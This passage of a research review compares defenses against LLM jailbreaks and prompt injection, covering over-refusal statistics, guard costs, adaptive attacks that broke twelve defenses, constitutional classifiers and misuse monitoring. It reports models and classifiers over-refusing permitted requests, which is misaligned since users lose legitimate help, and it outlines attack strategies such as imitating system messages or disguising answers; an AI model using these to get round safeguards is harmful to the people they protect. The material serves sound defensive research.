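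Removing the prompt solved only part of the problem. Llama 2 still fully refused 15 of 25 questions that used dangerous-sounding words in a safe context, such as how to beat a partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, so the model learned to react to the words themselves.

For Mistral, a safety prompt offered a much better tradeoff. It cut the number of unsafe questions the model fully answered from 128 to 7 out of 200, while raising refusals of safe questions from 4 to 47 out of 250. But the prompt worked unevenly, so the model refused to justify discrimination against Romani people, for example, and still justified it against disabled people.

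### Over-refusal in 2026

Safety prompts still increase refusals, but by far less on the best current models than on Llama 2. When Mia and colleagues tested Self-Reminder on XSTest, it raised over-refusal by 14 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by only 2.4 points on the newer Qwen 3.5 4B.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a similar comparison for much stronger models. Anthropic tested them in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It ran each model without a system prompt and then with the prompt from its chat service, claude.ai, which includes safety instructions. It turned off the classifiers normally used with the models.

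| Model | Harmful answers, no prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt removed between 60% and 91% of the harmful answers and raised over-refusal by less than one percentage point on every model. The test used ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks, and Anthropic graded the answers strictly. Many of Fable 5.1's failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

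Further training can also improve how a model handles unsafe requests while reducing its refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI reports both improvements in GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures in its summary of the results.

Guard classifiers currently cause the largest losses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

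*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately chose a broad classifier because building a precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, so false alarms do less harm because the user still gets an answer. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

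Attackers can make false alarms more common even when their attacks fail. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding some safeguards from users. Attackers can't easily probe a safeguard they can't see, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and cause few false alarms. Anthropic later called hiding the safeguards the wrong choice and warned that visible ones would block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

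### What a 1% false alarm rate means

A guard's error rates on a test set are a poor guide to how many real users it will block, because harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

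| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The guard blocks about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one, and only 8% of its alarms are correct. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the guard catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

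For half of the alarms to be correct here, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. Catching more attacks would help very little, because at a 1% false alarm rate only 9% of alarms would be correct even if the guard caught all 1,000 harmful requests.

The guard's benefit is also smaller than the 900 blocked attacks suggest. If the model behind the guard would have refused 95% of them anyway, the guard prevents 45 harmful answers and blocks 222 harmless requests for each one. Whether that is too many depends on how serious the harm is. It would be far too many for a guard against rude jokes, but Anthropic accepted a much higher rate in biology because it thought misuse there could be catastrophic.

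Over-refusal scores can overstate how often a guard blocks harmless requests in practice, because XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. If 1% of the harmless requests in the example look dangerous, and a guard blocks 10% of those and no other harmless requests, it blocks 999 harmless requests in a million, or 0.1%.

Under the same assumption and at Fable 5.1's rates, the claude.ai prompt would cause roughly 34 extra refusals among the 9,990 sensitive but harmless requests and prevent roughly 49 harmful answers to the 1,000 harmful ones. That is a far better trade-off than the guard's, but it depends on a very capable model and on attackers who ask plainly.

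### Tokens and computing costs

Xu and colleagues classify defenses by when they require extra computation. Circuit Breakers requires it during training. Self-Reminder and Llama Guard add computation to a single pass through each request, while SmoothLLM needs several passes.

In one set of measurements, Self-Reminder added 87 tokens per request and Llama Guard added 636, about seven times as many. The guard doesn't necessarily cost seven times as much, because the main model processes the reminder, while the guard processes its own tokens and is often a much smaller model.

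Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. Llama Guard seems to have had 8 billion parameters in this test. If the main model is the same size, the guard needs about seven times as much computation as the reminder. The two need equal computation if the main model has about 58 billion parameters (636 × 8 ≈ 87 × 58), and the reminder needs more if the main model is larger.

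Suppose reading a million tokens costs $1 with a large main model and $0.10 with the guard. At these invented prices, the reminder costs $87 a day and the guard about $64, so a short prompt on an expensive model can cost as much as a separate guard.

Prompt caching can lower both costs. When many requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them, which saves most of the work of processing it again. Caching only works up to the first token that differs. A safety prompt at the start of the system prompt can be cached, but Self-Reminder's second sentence comes after the user's message, so the model has to process it every time. The same is true of RPO's defensive suffix. Llama Guard's list of categories comes before the conversation and rarely changes, so much of its input can be cached too.

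A prompt can also change the length of the answer, and providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. If written tokens cost $5 per million and a reminder makes the average answer 20 tokens longer, the extra writing costs $100 a day at a million requests a day, more than reading the reminder does. Intention analysis and goal prioritization are especially likely to add to this cost, because they ask the model to write down its view of the request first. Refusals are usually short, so they save money.

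### Waiting for a guard

An input guard can run before the main model or at the same time. If it runs first, every user waits for it. If both run together, a fast guard adds almost no delay, but the service pays to generate the start of answers that the guard then blocks.

Output guards pose a harder choice because chat assistants normally show an answer as they write it. If an assistant writes 50 tokens a second and the guard checks only finished answers, the user waits ten seconds, plus the time the check takes, before seeing any of a 500-token answer.

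The alternative is to check the answer as it streams. The guard might read the text after every 50 tokens, so the user waits about one second for the first piece. But a harmful answer can seem harmless at first, and the user may have read part of it before the guard reacts. Repeated checks also require more computation. A guard that starts from the beginning each time reads 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 500, for a total of 2,750 tokens instead of 500. Caching the text it has already read removes most of this extra work.

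In Mai and colleagues' test, SmoothLLM delayed responses by an average of 0.83 seconds when it used only two altered copies of each request, though they note that their timings were not precise.

### Paying for training

Safety fine-tuning adds no tokens to each request, so its training cost is spread over more requests as traffic grows. R2D2, the adversarial training method from HarmBench, took 128 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, or $384 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. If input tokens for the same model cost $0.10 per million, Self-Reminder adds $8.70 a day at a million requests per day. The R2D2 training therefore costs about as much as using Self-Reminder for 44 days.

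That figure covers only computing. The developer also needs training data, people to run the training, and tests to check that the model still answers ordinary questions well. The developer has to pay for all of this again with each new base model, but can often reuse a prompt or guard after only retesting it. A low-traffic service may therefore never recover the cost of training, even if each run is cheap.

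### The cost of changing a defense

A company can edit a safety prompt and send the new version with the next request. Anthropic did this with the claude.ai prompt in June 2026 to correct its new models' answers about self-harm.

A safety prompt protects only the products that use it. In Anthropic's September tests of long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved properly throughout 84% of them without a system prompt and 100% on claude.ai, which uses one. Developers who access the model directly don't get the claude.ai prompt automatically, so Anthropic advises them to write their own safety instructions.

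A system prompt edit that takes a minute to write can take days to test. Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to a system prompt sometimes made a model answer a request it had refused, or refuse one it had answered. A developer who adds a sentence to stop one kind of harmful answer therefore has to retest the model on other harmful requests and on harmless ones.

Retraining a guard takes longer but doesn't change the main model. Anthropic spent several weeks on the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define what to block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Guards that read their policy at run time don't need retraining, but the developer still has to test the new rules.

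Only someone with a model's weights can retrain it, or let a customer do so through a fine-tuning service. This matters most when a new version gets worse in some respect. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A security company that uses Sonnet 5 can try to reduce those refusals with a better prompt, but has to wait for Anthropic to change the training behind them.

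## Which defenses hold up when the attacker adapts?

Most of the attack success rates in the earlier comparisons come from attacks that nobody had tuned to the defense being tested. When attackers tune them, most published defenses fail. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

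### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

The 12 defenses were three prompts, three fine-tuning methods, four detectors and two methods that rely on a secret check. Nasr and colleagues had four ways of searching for an attack:

- A gradient method uses the model's internals to estimate which tokens to change.
- In the reinforcement learning method, a language model proposes attacks, and training on their scores makes its next proposals better.
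- A genetic search keeps the best candidates and has a language model write variations on them.
- More than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand in an online competition.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors probably explain little of the result.

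| Defense | Type | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreak | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tuning | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tuning | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detector | Prompt injection | over 90% |
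| PIGuard | Detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Secret check | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, failed in every case, but its test measured accuracy on a substituted task rather than a success rate. Several of these defenses had looked excellent in static tests. One benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

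Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure, so the tasks and attacks differ, and they warn that the figures in the table are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that a detector protects better than Circuit Breakers. The detectors also faced only prompt injections, which often look harmless and so may be harder to detect than a request for a weapon.

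The automated attack on the detectors also had the advantage of seeing each detector's confidence score. A company that returns only a stock refusal reveals much less. But the human participants succeeded in every scenario they attacked, even with limited feedback, and found 123 successful injections against the detectors under the strictest setting. On a selection of scenarios that both attacked, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

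The study's larger gap for this comparison of defenses is that it left out Self-Reminder, Llama Guard and ordinary refusal training. Its only evidence on safety prompts against jailbreaks comes from RPO, which uses an unreadable string of tokens that isn't typical of what developers write.

### Why each kind of defense gives way

Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without the defensive prompts. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a safety prompt moves both harmful and harmless questions toward refusal without separating them better. Such a prompt can make a model refuse an attack that would otherwise have barely succeeded, but a better-disguised request still works, and a long search will usually find one. RPO's defensive string came from a search against a few known kinds of attack, which did not include a reinforcement learning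 attacker.

Fine-tuning fails for a similar reason when the training data contain a fixed set of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to resist examples of prompt injection. The new attacks succeeded mostly by imitating system messages, because the training had not made the models resistant enough to such imitations.

The study puts Circuit Breakers in the same group, but the explanation fits it less well because Circuit Breakers trains on harmful answers rather than attacks. Perhaps the model can represent a harmful answer in ways its training set didn't cover. Schwinn's earlier attack on Circuit Breakers required the model's weights, but the reinforcement learning attack used readable text.

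Nasr and colleagues think training is more promising if it searches for new attacks while the model learns. This approach has worked for image classifiers, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. R2D2, which ran GCG inside its training loop, shows the same limit in language models, since it resisted GCG far better than it resisted PAIR.

A detector has a different problem. Suppose it gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) and blocks everything above a threshold *t*. The attacker needs only one input for which

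*s*(*x*) ≤ *t* and the model's answer is harmful.

The defender is safe only if no such input exists among all the texts a person could write. Lowering *t* removes some of these inputs but also blocks more harmless requests. The search is much easier if the attacker can see the score, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 shows that a change helped even though the detector still blocked the input. An attacker who sees only refusals can't tell that the second version scored lower.

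### What repetition does to a low success rate

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can benefit from trying again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Success becomes more likely than not after only 35 tries.

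| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A defense that cuts each try's chance of success to a tenth forces the attacker to make about ten times as many tries for the same overall chance of success. Whether that matters depends on how much effort each try takes. A program can easily send 1,000 messages, but a person who writes each one by hand may give up.

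The assumption that tries are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. A 2% success rate might mean that two requests in 100 always work and the other 98 never do, so repeating a failed request achieves nothing. But an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next try, so the chance of success per try rises.

The defender can also limit *n*, the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with a 2% chance per try has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets 100 tries and an 87% chance of succeeding. A person who has downloaded the model's weights faces no such limit.

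### A classifier trained from a written policy

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have held up much better than these 12 defenses, although attackers have broken them too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a written policy on a narrow subject, such as chemical weapons, into two guard classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs.

1. People write a list of forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and a list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry.
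2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on both lists.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks, and the developers add a large pool of harmless conversations.
5. The developers fine-tune two language models on the result.

The list of permitted content is meant to limit over-refusal. Without it, the classifiers would be trained on few examples of harmless chemistry and might learn to block the whole subject.

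The output guard has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the training loss is

L = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and it keeps the guard from drifting too far from a normal language model. In the last part of training, *p*ₜ is the highest estimate so far rather than the latest one, because in use a single high score stops the answer for good.

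### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers told them how the system was built and let them revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

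The target was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and nobody got answers to more than six across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which was too much for a usable product.

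An improved version was much more practical. It cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a large set of artificial jailbreaks about chemical weapons. It raised refusals on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The improved version also required 23.7% more compute.

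These figures, the best known for constitutional classifiers, come from a static test. The jailbreaks included types missing from the training data and some written to get past classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to this version's decisions. The 4,700 hours of adaptive attacks targeted an earlier prototype.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that 339 people passed at least one of eight questions and together spent about 3,700 hours on the system. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

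The demonstration made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal might have to test instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have retrained them against a new attack and investigated people who kept triggering them.

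### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original pair of guards. Some attacks spread a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Both kinds of attack worked because neither guard checked the whole exchange. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request, but this increased the compute needed for the guard by half.

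To save money, they run a cheaper check before it. This check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses hidden states the main model already computes. The probe's raw score at token *t* is *z*ₜ = *W*·ψₜ + *b*, where ψₜ represents the hidden states at that token and the probe learns *W* and *b*. In an example with an open model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

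Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because the labels apply to complete exchanges. A harmful answer can open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to find that paragraph suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives *z̄*ₜ, and then use the loss

L = Σ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ).

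The weights *w*ₜ are largest where the probe's harm scores are highest, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates there. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds little to the loss. The loss heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, since one false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer.

In the finished system, the probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The final score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone.

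The researchers then paid people to attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the original pair of guards.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
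|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at roughly 1% of the main model's computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The post also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the older published figure. In the newer paper's own test, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

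The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the rates in the table. If it were as vulnerable as the original pair, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the program found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

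### Why the two sets of results differ

Nasr and colleagues broke nearly every defense they tested, but Anthropic's testers needed thousands of hours to find a few serious attacks. This is partly because three of the four detectors in the first study are small classifiers trained on known attacks, while Anthropic fine-tuned much larger models on a wide variety of synthetic ones.

How well a guard holds up also depends on the subject it covers. A guard that only blocks help with chemical weapons can be strict because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for it. A guard against all harmful requests can't be as strict, because it also has to handle crime novels, medical questions and computer security, where people often use the same words innocently. The success of constitutional classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how a general guard such as Llama Guard would do under equally determined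 attack.

The studies also count success differently. Nasr and colleagues count an attack that works on one target, but Anthropic mainly counts strategies that work on most or all of its questions. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the prototype's ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and four contained such answers to the hardest. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, attackers had broken the prototype even though it refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

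Sharma and colleagues defend their measure with a simple model of a dangerous project. In it, someone without training needs correct help at every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the project has ten steps and the person has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But the calculation treats the steps as independent and allows only one try at each. If the person could recognize a bad answer and ask three times, the chance per step would rise to 94% and the chance of getting all ten to about 52%.

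### Broken, or only expensive to break?

The two ways of counting reflect a dispute about what a defense is for. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. They hold that a defense isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, and that one that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no real security. They accept that some systems, such as encryption, are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but a few days of computing time is far less than that.

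An argument for this standard is that jailbreaking takes less effort over time. Someone may need a week to find a jailbreak that others can reuse in a minute after reading about it. Better tools also reduce the effort, and language models can now do much of the searching.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, instead measures how much effort a jailbreak takes. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, so all of those defenses had failed by the stricter standard. But in tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier system and more than seven hours from the later one. A jailbreak that was already public worked on the earlier system, but the later one required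 a new jailbreak.

UK AISI argues that such delays are useful even though they are temporary. As AI gets cheaper, weaker or less careful developers will eventually offer the same dangerous abilities without safeguards. Good defenses on the leading systems give people time to prepare before then, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

Seven hours is still a rough measure because it comes from one expert team and two systems, and a newcomer would probably take far longer. Defenses against biological misuse were also much stronger than those in most other areas. In a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume a more capable model will be harder to break.

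Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising attacks to a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A count of successful jailbreaks doesn't reflect this loss unless the judge checks the quality of the answers. The difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

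### One narrow jailbreak and a suspended model

The dispute had practical consequences in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

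Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer today. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for the ones that work. It said that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases of leading models. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. The government's letter gave no specific reasons, so it is unclear whether officials objected to any jailbreak at all or thought this one was more serious than Anthropic did.

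The government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, as Poireault (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Treating every jailbreak as urgent therefore inconveniences users who never attack anything.

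Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have proposed to grade jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and how many tries it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

The first two criteria measure what the attacker gains, which success rates and hour counts don't capture, and the last two measure effort.

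Critics object to leaving such grades to the companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers judge reports by their own opaque rules and should fix any jailbreak urgently. It doesn't reject grading altogether, since it also calls on developers to publish their rules for judging severity.

### Catching the attacker between tries

If the attacker's effort matters, then interrupting the attacker matters too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitoring method for this. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and the same model labels the conversation for possible harm and for how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, these labels flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the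 most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

Repeated attempts now make the attacker more likely to be flagged. If each attempt had an independent 78% chance of a flag, the chance of avoiding one across five attempts would be about 0.05%. Attempts by the same person are not independent, though, and a prompt that tricks the model into answering may also affect how it labels the conversation. Even a 1% false positive rate will eventually flag many harmless people who use the model often, so a company can't simply close every flagged account.

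Nicholas Carlini, one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, also co-authored the work on self-assessment. A researcher can believe that no current filter is robust and still want a company to run several of them.

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer, of whom 950 paste in one published jailbreak and give up if it fails, while the other 50 keep searching until they succeed. A weak filter that stops 90% of the published jailbreaks reduces the number who get an answer from 1,000 to 145. That prevents most of the harm if the answer is a crude scam email, but not if it is a usable recipe for a nerve agent, because then the people who matter are the 50 persistent ones, and the filter stops none of them.

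## Do the defenses add up when they are combined?

A guard classifier adds less protection to a safety-trained model if it tends to miss the same attacks that beat the model. Suppose that 40% of attacks would beat the model and that the guard misses 30% of all attacks. If the guard also misses 30% of the attacks that beat the model, 12% of all attacks succeed. But those attacks may be harder for the guard too. If it misses 70% of them, 28% of all attacks succeed, even though its overall miss rate is still 30%. Out of 100 attacks, the guard would then miss 28 that beat the model and only two that the model would have refused.

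*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for layered defenses, which multiplies the miss rates and holds only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a more general formula for two layers that face the same attacks:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With ρ = 0 the formula gives 12% in the example, and the 28% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71.

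Even if every attack the guard missed also beat the model, 30% would succeed, which is still lower than the 40% that succeed without the guard. Adding a filter that can only block answers can't raise the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, but adding a safety prompt can, because it changes what the model writes.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their comparison. WildGuard blocked half of the DrAttack prompts but lowered the attack's success rate only from 10% to 8%. If WildGuard and the model had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to 5%.

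### Why layers fail on the same attacks

One cause is that some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna behind seven different safeguards, one at a time, and recorded which of 100 requests got through each. The guard classifier blocked almost everything. Among the other safeguards, the results for any two had an average correlation of 0.585. Two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard were correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.62. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a defense removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

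Layers can also miss the same attacks because they share a base model or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on benchmark questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. A second, better guard may therefore add less protection than its own test score suggests.

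Defenses that use different methods seem to share fewer failures. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models used as judges missed many of the same dangerous actions, while a judge and a list of fixed text rules failed almost independently.

### Forty-eight combinations on Mistral

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested four short safety instructions on Mistral 7B, two about jailbreaks and two about malware. He paired every subset of the instructions with each of three filter settings, which made 48 set-ups. The filter was a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It scored each request and answer together for harm, from 0 to 1, and replaced the answer with a stock refusal if the score reached a threshold. Abdulkadir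 calls the 0.8 threshold "strict" and the 0.5 threshold "mild", although the 0.8 threshold blocks less.

Each set-up received 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of final answers that the classifier labeled harmful. The rows with instructions average all combinations with at least one instruction, except one missing from the published results.

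| Set-up | Malware requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, no filter | 48 | 98 | 42 |
| Instructions only | 50 | 98 | 39 |
| Filter at 0.5 only | 44 | 90 | 22 |
| Instructions and filter at 0.5 | 43 | 90 | 23 |
| Filter at 0.8 only | 38 | 90 | 32 |
| Instructions and filter at 0.8 | 48 | 93 | 28 |

On average, adding the instructions lowered the attack rates for malware and jailbreaks by no more than about a percentage point at any filter setting. With the filter at 0.8, the malware rate was ten points higher with instructions than without them. But the figure without instructions comes from a single set-up with 50 requests, so the gap is only about five answers and may be due to chance. Adding the filter at 0.5 to the instructions lowered the malware rate from 50% to 43% and the jailbreak rate from 98% to 90%. Abdulkadir concludes that prompts and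 filtering together handle harmless requests better than filtering alone. Some combinations did, but at the 0.5 threshold they were on average no better than the filter alone.

Even the 90% for jailbreaks is doubtful, because the classifier that filtered the answers also scored them. At the 0.5 threshold, the filter had already replaced every answer the classifier considered harmful with a stock refusal. If the scoring used the same threshold, which the paper doesn't specify, the remaining "successes" must be these refusals, which the classifier flagged because of the request beside them. This would explain why 14 of the 16 set-ups at that threshold have exactly the same jailbreak rate. The filter may have stopped far more attacks than the table shows.

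The column for harmless requests doesn't measure over-refusal either, since a needless refusal would usually count as a harmless answer. The timing results are easier to trust. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to answers that took about eight seconds to write. An automatic search also found combinations about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time, though it was optimizing for the same classifier's scores.

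### Adding a reminder to guards

Xu and colleagues call for hybrid defenses but tested each defense alone. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested many combinations with a separate judge. They ran five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, allowed between 5 and 80 attempts per request, and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt worked.

The table shows the average share of successful attacks that each combination stopped, with and without Self-Reminder. It also shows the change in answer quality on ordinary requests, which the researchers measured on three other models. The input guards are Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the output guards are Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

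| Guards | Stopped, no reminder | Stopped, with reminder | Quality, no reminder | Quality, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.1% | – | −6.7% |
| Input | 82.3% | 85.6% | −7.0% | −8.1% |
| Output | 83.7% | 83.7% | −7.4% | −9.2% |
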